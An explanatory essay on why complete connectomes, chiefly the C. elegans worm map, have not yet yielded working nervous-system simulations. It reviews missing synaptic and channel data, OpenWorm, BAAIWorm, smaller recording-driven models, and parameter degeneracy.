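# Why complete wiring diagrams have not yet yielded working nervous-system simulations

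## What a connectome records and what a simulation needs

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent soil worm about a millimetre long. The hermaphrodite, its usual sex, has 302 neurons, and the same 302 occupy almost the same places in every animal. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) published the first map of a whole nervous system in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. It shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many points of contact. Neuroscientists now call such a map a connectome.

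Forty years later, nobody has used this map to write a program that behaves like the worm across the range of conditions a worm encounters. Several groups have tried, including the open-source project OpenWorm, and their models reproduce particular behaviours. In *How far are we from human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, Muir (2026) estimated that re-creating a small animal's brain function was still some years away. The worm's biology is also not fully understood. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) examined the updated maps of both sexes and reported that the functions of many neurons remain unknown.

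Neuroscientists disagree about how much this counts against the map. At a debate described in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Anthony Movshon of New York University argued that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who has studied the animal for decades, told the magazine that much of what the field knows about the worm's rapid behaviours came through the map. The touch reflex best supports Bargmann's view. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston identified likely touch sensors in the micrographs, killed them with a laser, and found that the worms no longer responded to a stroke from an eyebrow hair. Touch cells in the head connect to the circuit for crawling backwards and those in the tail to the circuit for crawling forwards, so the worm moves away from the touch. Emmons (2015) tells this story in *The beginning of connectomics* and adds that the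 circuits for other behaviours proved much harder to identify.

### From thin slices to a wiring diagram

Neurons contact each other in two main ways. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases transmitter molecules into a cleft, and receptors on the receiving neuron respond. At a gap junction, channels join two cells directly and let ions flow between them. The review *Gap junctions* gives the width of the cleft at a chemical synapse as 20 to 30 nanometres and the space at a gap junction as 2 to 3 nanometres. A light microscope cannot resolve membranes this close together, so researchers map them with an electron microscope, which needs very thin material.

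White and colleagues fixed their worms in osmium tetroxide to give the membranes contrast, set them in resin, and cut them crosswise with a diamond knife into slices about 50 nanometres thick. Working mostly by hand from about 8,000 photographic prints, they labelled every cut nerve fibre on each print and followed it from print to print until it reached a cell body. They then went along each fibre again and listed its synapses. Each synapse should appear on both partners' lists, so they re-examined any that appeared on only one. The project took 15 years, by Emmons's count. Laboratories today follow the same sequence, but software does most of the tracing and people correct it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the cost per finished neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish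 larvae.

The 1986 map lists about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 neuromuscular junctions (chemical synapses onto muscle) and 600 gap junctions. White and colleagues built this composite by joining several overlapping series of slices from different worms, including a male for a stretch of the rear body that no hermaphrodite series covered.

The map also lacked connection details for 58 motor neurons in the ventral cord, the nerve bundle along the belly that drives the body muscles. Varshney, Chen and colleagues filled in most of these details in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (preprint 2009, journal publication 2011). They used the Cambridge group's old micrographs and handwritten notes, and made new micrographs from the original slices where those were insufficient. They added or changed more than 3,000 contacts. Excluding the pharynx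 (the feeding organ, which has its own small nervous system) and three neurons without synapses onto other neurons, they counted 279 neurons with 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 neuromuscular junctions. They still judged the result to be about 90% complete. Many gap junctions were probably missing, because standard preparation makes them hard to see.

Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*, extended the map to 132 muscle cells and 26 other target organs in the hermaphrodite, and produced a matching map of the male. They also found that the original tracing had crossed the fibres of two neurons in the ventral cord, so that the one that runs to the head appeared to stop halfway. They reclassified three classes of supposed motor neurons as interneurons (neurons that relay signals between other neurons), and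 three classes of interneurons as motor neurons. They did not fully reconstruct some minor nerve cords, but confirmed synapses there by sampling several animals.

Variation between individuals raises a different doubt. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical hermaphrodites between hatching and adulthood. Synapses rose from about 1,300 to about 8,000, and about 43% of the connections between cells varied from animal to animal. The variable connections are mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each in adults against 6.6 for the stable ones, and they hold only 16% of all synapses. A composite map therefore probably has the strong connections right, but we cannot tell from anatomy whether the weak ones matter to behaviour.

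### The equation for one neuron

A simulation has to turn this static list into activity that changes over time, and the quantity most models follow is the voltage across each neuron's membrane. For neuron *i* with voltage $V_i$, a fairly general form is:

$$
C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_i\,(V_i-E_i)\;-\;\sum_k I_{ik}\;-\;\sum_j n_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,s_{ij}(t)\,(V_i-E_{ij})\;-\;\sum_j m_{ij}\,\gamma_{ij}\,(V_i-V_j)\;+\;I_i^{\text{ext}}(t)
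$$

The equation tracks electric charge. $C_i$ is the capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by one unit, and each term on the right is a current into or out of the cell. Capacitance depends mainly on membrane area, so a modeller can estimate it from the micrographs if the reconstruction includes each cell's full shape.

The first term on the right-hand side is the leak. Without input, the neuron drifts towards a resting voltage $E_i$ at a speed set by the leak conductance $g_i$, and a connectome contains neither value.

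Ion channels are protein pores that open and close as the voltage changes, and each type of channel *k* carries its own current $I_{ik}$. They determine whether a neuron responds to input with a sharp voltage spike, a long plateau or a brief rise that fades. Electron micrographs do not show which channels a membrane contains or how densely they are packed. Zanichelli and colleagues list ion channel distribution, receptor types and transmitter identity among the things that electron microscopy barely captures.

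For chemical synapses, the connectome supplies $n_{ij}$, the number of synapses from neuron *j* onto neuron *i*. This count is valuable because it is zero for most pairs, and the whole term for those pairs disappears. Among 279 neurons, the worm has 2,194 of the 77,562 possible one-way connections, or under 3%. Physical closeness would be a poor substitute for the map, since a worm neuron connects with only about 15% of the neurons it touches, according to Varshney and colleagues.

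The connectome does not supply values for the other symbols in that term. $w_{ij}$ is the strength of a single synapse, and $s_{ij}(t)$ is the fraction of its receptors open at a given moment, which rises and decays with time constants that differ from receptor to receptor. $E_{ij}$ is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the receiving cell, and it determines the synapse's sign. If $E_{ij}$ is well above the resting voltage, the synapse excites, and if it is below, the synapse usually inhibits. Varshney and colleagues could not tell from micrographs whether a worm synapse excites, inhibits or modulates. They gave every contact equal weight whatever its apparent size, and where their analysis needed signs they made a "rough guess" from the transmitter genes each neuron expresses. The signs are still largely guesswork. The 2026 paper *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that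 electrical recordings confirming them are lacking, and that modellers commonly treat the synapses of 26 neurons as inhibitory because those neurons release the transmitter GABA. Even the receiving cell can be ambiguous, because one release site often faces two cells at once.

Current flows through a gap junction in proportion to the voltage difference between the two cells. The connectome gives the number of junctions, $m_{ij}$, which is an undercount as noted above, but not the conductance of each, $\gamma_{ij}$. Some gap junctions may pass current in only one direction. Nobody had demonstrated this in the worm when Varshney and colleagues wrote, and micrographs would not show it.

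The last term, $I_i^{\text{ext}}$, is input from outside the network, mainly from the senses. To specify it, a modeller has to know how a smell or a touch becomes a current in a sensory neuron. In a moving animal, the input also depends on what the body has just done, so computing it accurately requires a model of the body and its surroundings.

Some signals between cells leave no visible contact to trace, so a connectome does not record them. White and colleagues warned in 1986 that their map would not match the working connections exactly. Some neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like signals that can act on cells well beyond any synapse, and others may release hormones that reach many distant targets. White and colleagues also suspected that current leaks between fibres that run side by side.

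A rough count for the worm gives 7,654 unknown numbers, not including any for ion channels. The count assumes that every chemical connection has its own strength, sign and time constant, each of the 514 gap-junction connections has its own conductance, and every neuron has its own leak and resting voltage. These numbers are free parameters. The data do not determine them, so the modeller must choose or fit them. In practice, modellers reduce their number by making assumptions, for instance that all synapses share one strength per contact. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a popular but drastic simplification. It omits ion channels, sums its inputs, leaks charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. A connectome-constrained model takes its connections from a connectome and gets its other numbers by assuming, borrowing or fitting them.

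### Simulation, emulation and what counts as working

A program could match a worm's behaviour without containing anything like a worm's nervous system. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), formally distinguishes simulation from emulation. Its definitions apply to a system that produces outputs and whose state $x$ changes by a rule $f$. A model that starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs is a simulation if its outputs agree with the system's within some tolerance. It is an emulation if its rule of change is also the same as $f$, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, in which case tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model's outputs no longer match the system's. They suggest a softer standard, under which the model's error need only be smaller than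 the noise already present in the brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and define it relative to a stated level of biophysical detail. They call a model an emulation if it matches the outputs *because* it reproduces the same internal causes at that level. Their example of a simulation that isn't an emulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent an answer.

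Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation". The summary on their website lists its requirements: the model must include approximately all the neurons, take its connections from an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguish diverse cell types, use at least point neurons (model cells without spatial extent, such as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons), and run at the timescale of neuronal spikes. The list includes neither learning nor neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons and synapses respond. A model can meet every requirement and still predict badly, because the requirements specify only the type of model.

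The full report defines "whole brain" as at least 90% of the neurons, while the website defines it as 95% of the neurons and 95% of the brain's volume. If the worm's entire nervous system counts as its brain, a model of Varshney's 279 neurons covers 92% of it, which meets the report's definition but not the website's.

Meeting either threshold does not guarantee that a model works. A simulation works if it matches the animal's movements or recorded neural activity in situations not used to set its free parameters. An emulation must also respond as the animal does when an experimenter silences or excites a chosen neuron. A model with the wrong internal causes may match ordinary behaviour but fail this second test.

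Such tests use a few standard methods. Calcium imaging records activity using a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say it typically captures 1 to 30 images a second and, at best, covers roughly half the worm's neurons. Optogenetics switches genetically altered neurons on or off with light. In a rewired control, researchers run the same model on scrambled connections, and the difference in accuracy measures what the real wiring contributes.

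### The complete maps

Besides the worm, the complete maps that matter most for simulation come from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. The FlyWire consortium's map of an adult female brain, published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. It leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, where the motor neurons for the legs and wings are located. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, who helped make the newer Brain and Nerve Cord map (BANC), described the earlier fly maps as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. BANC, published in June 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of one adult female, with about 160,000 neurons, and traces many of them to the muscles and organs they serve.

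*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of an adult male fruit fly. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports 125 million connections and describes the map as the largest brain map to date. No complete connectome exists for any mammal. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons.

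## Attempts to simulate the worm since 1986

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of nematode crawling in 1991, five years after the wiring diagram. A 2025 history of worm simulations in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher who is trying to build one, starts with their paper. The model covered only movement. Simulating the nervous system is harder because the model neurons must also determine when the animal crawls, turns or stops.

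Two groups set out to model the whole animal in the late 1990s. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, was meant to include the body, every neuron, every synapse and a full set of senses. According to OpenWorm's history of the field, the Oregon group published four papers on parts of the model in 1997 and 1998 but never finished the whole model. The Perfect C. elegans Project in Tokyo released an initial report in about 1998 and nothing after it.

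The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University got further. In 2004 and 2005 it described a simulated worm that backed away from a virtual poke on the head but did little else. The team had the wiring of the motor circuit but not the strengths of its connections, so it used machine learning to find strengths that made the model retreat when poked. Because the model was fitted to retreat, the retreat is not evidence that the model was right. Many other sets of strengths might have produced the same behavior, and nobody had measurements from real worms to choose between them.

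Over the next few years most modellers concentrated on the worm's body. Jordan Boyle and Netta Cohen at the University of Leeds published a two-dimensional model of crawling in 2009, and Roger Mailler at the University of Tulsa published a three-dimensional one in 2010. In Russia, Andrey Palyanov began CyberElegans in 2007, a project that joined a simulated nerve network to simulated muscles and later became part of OpenWorm.

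### Nemaload

David Dalrymple started Nemaload in 2011 because he thought the earlier projects lacked the right data. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his argument at length. Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component symbol erased and only the wires left. An engineer could not rebuild a radio from such a drawing, because a wire could lead to a resistor, a capacitor or a transistor.

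Dalrymple proposed to identify the components by experiment. An automated microscope would use optogenetics to disturb single neurons in a living worm and record how the rest of the network responded. A statistical model would then select the most informative neuron to disturb next, and the cycle would repeat thousands of times. Dalrymple expected to finish within two or three years.

Dalrymple left Nemaload in 2012, although OpenWorm's history dates the project's end to October 2013. It produced no simulation. He later wrote that with $1 million in seed funding, he would not have had to cancel it when he did. The instruments were also immature. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus developed the GCaMP6 family, the bright calcium sensors that made this kind of recording practical, between 2013 and 2015. In May 2014, a team from MIT presented a method for viewing all of the worm's neurons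 at once. Even with these tools, tracking individual neurons is hard because the worm bends constantly and deforms its brain as it moves.

### OpenWorm

On 1 January 2010 Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole *C. elegans* brain. Stephen Larson, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, took up the idea, and in early 2011 the two founded OpenWorm with another engineer, Matteo Cantarelli. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) described the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They built the software in modules so that others could replace a part when better data arrived.

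One of the two main programs, c302, turns the connectome into equations for neurons and muscles. The user chooses the level of detail, from simple integrate-and-fire neurons to neurons divided into many compartments. The default setting uses Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which model the currents through ion channels, and graded synapses, which transmit more or less strongly depending on the sending cell's voltage, without requiring a spike. Graded synapses suit the worm because few of its neurons are thought to spike.

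c302 also calculates the calcium level in each muscle cell and passes it to the other program, Sibernetic, which simulates the body. Sibernetic represents the worm and the liquid or gel around it as about 100,000 particles. It converts each muscle's calcium signal into a contraction, then computes how the body bends and pushes against its surroundings.

Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) report in *OpenWorm*, an overview of the project, that they had to set the activity of the neurons by hand in the combined simulation, so the network did not generate its own commands from what the worm sensed. The neurons drove the muscles, but neither the worm's posture nor its contact with the ground affected the neurons.

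Modelers also lacked data on the worm's ion channels. These are usually measured by patch clamping, in which an experimenter seals a glass electrode onto a cell and records the currents through its membrane. Sarma and colleagues found such recordings for only a small minority of the worm's channel types, so for the rest they relied on related channels in other organisms. Contributors copied the curves from published graphs and used search algorithms to find parameters that reproduced them. This is a reasonable stopgap because most worm ion channels have relatives in vertebrates, but a related channel may not open at the same voltage or speed.

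The published example of forward crawling involved larger simplifications. *c302*, the 2018 paper on the network software, describes a circuit of 39 neurons driving the body wall muscles. The modellers took the wiring from the connectome but overwrote some of the connections. They gave every synaptic connection the same weight, regardless of how many synapses the connectome lists between the two cells, because nobody had measured the real weights.

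OpenWorm has relied mostly on volunteers and small sums of money. It raised $121,000 on Kickstarter in May 2014. Google's Summer of Code, which pays new contributors to open-source software, sponsored two volunteers that summer and one the next, and Amazon donated computing credits in 2015. More recently, online donations have funded small stipends for junior researchers. The project has also advertised a research post at University College London. Sarma's overview had 19 authors, including employees of the accounting firm Ernst & Young and the defence company Raytheon. By comparison, the European Union's Human Brain Project, which tried to simulate a human brain and did not succeed, received about 1 billion euros.

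In 2015 Larson told CNN that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. According to Asterisk's 2025 article, the project had made no substantial progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation in the previous ten years because of a lack of data.

OpenWorm is still active and has become more systematic. In *Archived Projects & Historical Context*, it acknowledges that its early prototypes had no quantitative acceptance criteria. In February, OpenWorm (2026) drew up a roadmap for expanding the present 302-neuron simulation to all 959 cells of the adult body outside the germ line. According to OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this will take about 18 months, and the project has too few contributors. Two posts that it calls critical, the integration maintainer and the validation maintainer, are vacant. Sensory feedback has not yet been added, and OpenWorm's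 *Design Documents* place it in the fourth of six phases.

Crawling is the only behaviour OpenWorm says it simulates today. In its documentation, OpenWorm describes the core of the simulation as working and validated, with speed, wavelength and frequency within 15% of recordings of real worms. As evidence, it cites simulations lasting 15 milliseconds. If that means simulated time, it is far too short to measure a crawling frequency, since a worm takes a second or more to complete one wave of its body. The project has run longer simulations, including one lasting five seconds, but it is still reviving the software that compares simulated movement with real movement.

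Projects outside OpenWorm have reused its components. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) builds on c302 to run worm circuits on Loihi 2, an Intel chip designed for networks of spiking neurons. The most ambitious model to reuse OpenWorm's work came from China.

### BAAIWorm

Lei Ma's group at Peking University published BAAIWorm in December 2024. The model uses OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse models and body model, and adds feedback from the environment to the neurons, which OpenWorm lacked. Accounts by Zanichelli and colleagues and by Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center make it possible to reconstruct the work step by step.

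The group first modelled five neurons for which patch-clamp recordings existed, including sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons, and adjusted the model cells until their currents at different voltages matched the recordings. Each model neuron has a realistic shape, divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and the group used 14 types of ion channel across the model. The other 131 neurons had no comparable recordings, so the group sorted them by function and assigned their parameters accordingly.

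BAAIWorm's network connects 136 neurons according to the connectome. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026), a robotics paper that reuses the network, lists 15 sensory neurons, 41 interneurons and 80 motor neurons, with 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions. The imaging centre announced BAAIWorm as a simulation of the entire 302-neuron system, but the network contains only 45% of those neurons. In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) more accurately call it a model of a sensorimotor circuit.

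The group inferred the missing strengths and signs of these connections from calcium imaging, which shows which pairs of neurons tend to be active together. These correlations form a table with values from −1 to 1. An optimisation program repeatedly adjusted properties such as connection weights and synaptic delays until the simulated neurons produced a similar table. The program was not constrained by what is known about each neuron's transmitter, so it could make a synapse inhibitory in the model even if the real one is excitatory.

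The final mean squared error was 0.076, and its square root gives a typical error of about 0.28 for each pair. A pair with a true correlation of 0.5 might therefore come out at 0.2 or 0.8. The fit captures the broad pattern of activity but misses much about individual pairs. Even a much smaller error would not show that the fitted strengths match those in the animal. According to OpenWorm's own documentation, many different sets of values would very likely produce a lifelike worm.

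Finally, the group gave the network a body in a simulated fluid. The body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra and has 96 muscles in four rows of 24. Simplified physics lets the program run at 30 frames per second. Food creates a concentration gradient in the fluid, and the concentration at the worm's position drives the sensory neurons. Their signals pass through the network to the muscles, which move the body and so change the concentration it senses. The simulated worm travels towards the food along a zigzag path, much as real worms do.

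Most of BAAIWorm's agreement with biology comes from fitting. The group fitted the five single-neuron responses to patch-clamp data and the pattern of correlations to calcium imaging. The zigzag path is harder to classify. It appears only when the network, body and food gradient run together, so it does not simply restate the neural data. But *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) notes that BAAIWorm's builders used machine learning to fit many parameters, with an emphasis on producing coordinated forward movement. Forward movement is therefore a weak test of the wiring.

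The group's virtual experiments come closer to predictions. When the group removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions, activity across the network changed and forward movement got worse. But deleting a whole class of connections would damage almost any network that had been fitted with those connections in place. Silencing one neuron in the model and comparing the result with the same operation in a living worm would be much more informative.

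The robotics paper shows that successful behaviour can reveal little about a network. The researchers kept BAAIWorm's connection strengths fixed, fed camera images in through the 15 sensory neurons, and trained a separate program to convert the voltages of the 80 motor neurons into a robot's movements. The trained programs at the circuit's input and output adapt it to a task that no worm performs.

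### A smaller circuit driven by recordings

Morrison and Young criticised BAAIWorm for leaving out the most obvious feature of worm movement. A real worm crawls forward, reverses at irregular intervals, turns and crawls forward again. BAAIWorm swims steadily towards its target, and several earlier network models settled into a regular cycle. Morrison and Young reproduced the irregular switching with a much smaller model.

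Morrison and Young simulated 15 interneurons that help select the worm's direction of travel: five that promote forward movement, eight that promote reversal, and two that connect strongly with both groups. In the connectome, 137 other neurons send signals to these 15. Morrison and Young fed the model the activity of 112 of them from calcium recordings of living worms, rather than simulating it. They left out the other 25, which do not appear in the recordings.

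The activity $x_i$ of each simulated neuron follows a simplified relative of the equation in the previous section:

$$
\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_i) + \beta\sum_j W_{ij}\,(x_j-x_i) + \sum_j A_{ij}\,\sigma(x_j)
$$

Here $x_i$ is a standardised calcium signal instead of a voltage. The function $f_i$ gives each neuron a low and a high stable level, in rough agreement with electrical recordings. It also contains a bias that makes one level easier to hold than the other. The middle term represents gap junctions and the last represents chemical synapses, where $\sigma$ sets a neuron's influence to zero when its signal is below average.

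Morrison and Young took the relative gap-junction weights $W_{ij}$ from the connectome and set $A_{ij}$ to zero wherever two neurons have no synapse. They estimated everything else from recordings. They used linear regression on 22 recordings to estimate the sign and strength of each synapse and the bias of each neuron, then averaged the results into one set of values. They chose $\beta$, the overall influence of the gap junctions, to minimise the error. Finally, they adjusted the time constant $\tau$ until the simulated neurons switched as fast as the real ones.

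Over 12 minutes, the model driven by the recorded inputs switched between forward and reverse states in a pattern very close to the living animal's. It also reproduced the correlations between neurons and, for most cells, the distribution of activity levels. The average time spent in each state was similar, at between 0.2 and 0.33 minutes, but $\tau$ had been fitted to the switching speed, so this agreement was partly a result of the fitting.

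Morrison and Young's changes to the fitted model are more revealing. When they removed the synapses, the forward neurons stayed in step but no longer switched clearly between high and low activity, and when they removed the gap junctions, the neurons still switched but fell out of step. The two kinds of connection therefore have separate roles in the model, which experimenters could test in worms.

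Some of the simulated operations have also been done on real worms. Disconnecting the two RIB neurons cut the share of time the model spent moving forward from 0.46 to 0.23, mostly by replacing forward movement with pauses. This is roughly consistent with real worms, which crawl more slowly without RIB. Disconnecting the two AIB neurons lengthened forward runs in the model, as it does in worms. In one set of experiments, worms without AIB also reversed less often, which the model did not reproduce.

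Other tests showed the limits of such a small circuit. After exposure to heat, a real worm reverses more often for some time, but in the model the effect ended when the simulated stimulus did. Stimulating the forward neurons always inhibited the reversal neurons in the model, whereas in optogenetic experiments on living worms it both excited and inhibited them. Morrison and Young suspect that signals in the animal also travel through neurons outside the core group.

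Another problem is that some of the model's accuracy may come from the recorded inputs themselves. In a living worm, many of the 112 input neurons receive signals back from the 15 core neurons, so the recordings may already reflect the worm's switches between forward and reverse. The model can show how a small circuit might turn its inputs into switching, but it cannot run without recordings from a real worm.

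### Missing data or missing organisation

Participants say these projects stopped where they did because of either missing measurements or the way the work was organised and funded. Computing power does not explain it, because ordinary consumer hardware easily handles a worm simulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues note.

Dalrymple's circuit-diagram comparison is the best-known argument that missing data is the obstacle, and the models support it. Neither the Hiroshima team in 2004 nor the Peking group in 2024 had data on the strengths of the connections, so both estimated them by optimisation. Morrison and Young got closer to the real pattern of switching with far fewer neurons, largely because they could use recordings in which researchers had identified more than a hundred neurons by name. Atanas, Kim and colleagues did not publish those recordings until 2023.

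Larson puts more weight on organisation. In a 2021 interview he argued that no single laboratory has all the skills needed, from imaging to computational physics, and that the data are scattered across many groups in different formats. He called for an "Allen Institute for *C. elegans*", modelled on the Seattle institute that runs large neuroscience projects with permanent teams. Zanichelli and colleagues largely agree. They say the failures of the early worm projects contributed directly to the idea of focused research organisations, which bring specialists together to solve one technical problem. Nobody has yet set one up for the worm. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, for any species.

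The two explanations overlap more than their proponents suggest. Dalrymple wanted data but lacked the money to collect them, and Larson wanted an institute partly to make the missing measurements. Money could not have bought GCaMP6 in 2011, but since about 2015 the shortage of data seems to have resulted more from low spending on collecting them for this purpose. Small teams made most of the attempts to simulate the worm, so we can infer little from them about what a large, coordinated programme would have achieved.

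Larson and the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth disagreed in 2011 over whether modellers should start before the data exist. In an exchange posted online, Hayworth accepted that even a nanometre-scale scan of a whole brain would not be enough unless researchers could tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses in the images. He thought this could be solved, since anatomists already knew what signs to look for in some tissues, such as the retina, and would learn more by combining electron microscopy with recordings of activity. On this view, modellers should begin with tissue whose structure already reveals its function, which was not the case for the worm.

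Larson replied that no part of a mammal's brain was known in nearly as much detail as the worm. The retina had no connectome at the time and biologists still argued over its cell types, while every worm neuron had a name. Experiments on worms were also far cheaper and faster. Larson took Hayworth to mean that nobody should simulate the worm with the data then available, and rejected this. He argued that because modellers know that the signs of synapses are missing, they can put in provisional values and correct them after someone measures the real ones. Building the model early would show which measurements mattered most, and experimenters could then coordinate their work to fill its gaps.

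Larson was right that an early framework would be useful. OpenWorm's survey of ion channels showed how few anyone had recorded, and BAAIWorm's builders saved years of work by starting from OpenWorm's cells and body. He also hoped that measured values would replace provisional ones, but this has largely not happened. In 2018, seven years after the exchange, every synapse in c302's crawling circuit still had the same weight, and in 2024 BAAIWorm's builders still had to infer its connection strengths by optimisation.

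## The unmeasured properties of neurons and synapses

A provisional value does more harm in some circuits than in others. Some model circuits can keep working when a modeller doubles or halves their synapses, while others fail after a 1% change.

### The missing numbers

Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on the receiving cell's receptors as well as on the transmitter. Glutamate mostly excites neurons in the mammalian brain, but it inhibits them in the crab circuit described below. In the worm, a single olfactory neuron, AWC, releases glutamate onto two interneurons, exciting AIB and inhibiting AIY, because the two cells carry different receptors. Worm models that treat only GABA synapses as inhibitory therefore wrongly treat the connection from AWC to AIY as excitatory.

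The strength of a synapse depends on how much transmitter the sending cell releases and how many receptors respond to it. Modellers usually assume that ten synapses have ten times the effect of one, but the effect of a single synapse may differ between pairs of cell types. A synapse's strength also changes from moment to moment, since many synapses weaken when the sending cell is very active and uses up its ready supply of transmitter.

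Timing varies even more. Some receptors are themselves ion channels and open within about a millisecond. Others set off chemical reactions inside the cell, and their effect can take a second to build up and longer to fade.

For gap junctions the missing number is the conductance. Suppose an experimenter holds neuron 1 at a fixed voltage $V_1$ and neuron 2 has no other input. In the neuron equation given earlier, the leak and gap-junction currents in neuron 2 must then cancel, so that

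$$
\frac{V_2-E}{V_1-E}=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+g}
$$

where $E$ is the resting voltage of both cells, $g$ is the leak conductance of neuron 2 and $\gamma$ is the total conductance of the junctions between them. If $\gamma$ is ten times $g$, neuron 2 moves 91% as far from rest as neuron 1 and the two act almost as one cell. If $\gamma$ is a tenth of $g$, the figure is 9%. Both pairs could look the same in a connectome. The conductance depends partly on which proteins form the channels, and the worm has 25 genes for such proteins.

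Finally, each cell's ion channels determine how it responds to all these inputs. Most of the worm neurons that physiologists have recorded use graded signals, in which the voltage rises and falls smoothly, but the smell neuron AWA and the gut motor neuron AVL fire spikes, which nobody could have predicted from the wiring diagram. The worm lacks genes for the voltage-gated sodium channels that produce spikes in most animals, and physiologists long assumed that all its neurons used only graded signals.

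To record a worm neuron with an electrode, an experimenter has to glue the animal down, slit its skin and seal the electrode onto a cell body about two micrometres wide. Physiologists have done this for only a minority of the worm's 302 neurons. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) point out in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that one worm neuron can carry separate signals in different parts of the cell. A model with a single voltage per neuron cannot represent this.

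### Two neurons, one map

In 2013 Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, wrote that a wiring diagram alone would not yield "the dynamics of even two neurons" (quoted in Haspel et al.).

Suppose two neurons inhibit each other through ten synapses each and both receive a steady input of 1. Let $x$ and $y$ be their levels of activity, which cannot fall below zero, and let $w$ be the total strength of the inhibition in each direction, equal to the number of synapses times the strength of one. Each neuron moves towards the level set by its input and the inhibition it receives, with time constant $\tau$:

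$$
\tau\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+\max(0,\,1-wy),\qquad \tau\frac{dy}{dt}=-y+\max(0,\,1-wx)
$$

When the activity stops changing, $x=\max(0,1-wy)$ and $y=\max(0,1-wx)$. At a strength of 0.05 per synapse, $w$ is 0.5 and both neurons settle at 0.67. With the same map but a strength of 0.2 per synapse, $w$ is 2, and whichever neuron starts slightly more active settles at 1 and silences the other.

The behaviour switches at $w=1$, or 0.1 per synapse. While both neurons are active, subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the difference between them, $d=x-y$:

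$$
\tau\frac{dd}{dt}=(w-1)\,d
$$

If $w$ is below 1, the difference shrinks to zero. Both neurons then settle where $x=1-wx$, which gives $x=1/(1+w)$. If $w$ is above 1, any difference grows until one neuron reaches zero. The other rises to 1 and sends inhibition $w$, which exceeds the silent neuron's input of 1 and keeps it silent.

At exactly $w=1$ the difference stays constant, so any two levels that add up to 1 persist, and the pair can store a continuous quantity. The fly's heading circuit depends on a larger version of this effect.

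Whether the synapses excite or inhibit, and how quickly each neuron responds, can also change the outcome. If the synapses excite instead of inhibiting, both neurons settle at 2 when $w$ is 0.5. With inhibitory synapses, giving the neurons different time constants does not change where they settle at $w=0.5$, but at $w=2$, if both start from zero, the faster one gets ahead and silences the slower. A modeller would therefore have to know the strength of the synapses to tell whether they could safely ignore the time constants.

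The leech's heartbeat depends on real pairs of this kind, in which two neurons inhibit each other and fire in alternation. In *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012) modeled one pair using every combination of selected values for eight conductances. This gave 10.3 million versions with the same two-cell wiring, which they sorted into ten groups by activity, including spiking, silent and asymmetric.

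### Many sets of numbers for one rhythm

Fitting the missing numbers does not solve this problem because, as with the worm models, very different values can produce the same behaviour, which biologists call degeneracy. The standard example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Three of its neuron types, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts of spikes one after another in a repeating cycle called the pyloric rhythm.

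In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Versions with widely different values produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms. Prinz and colleagues suggested that healthy animals might differ from each other just as much.

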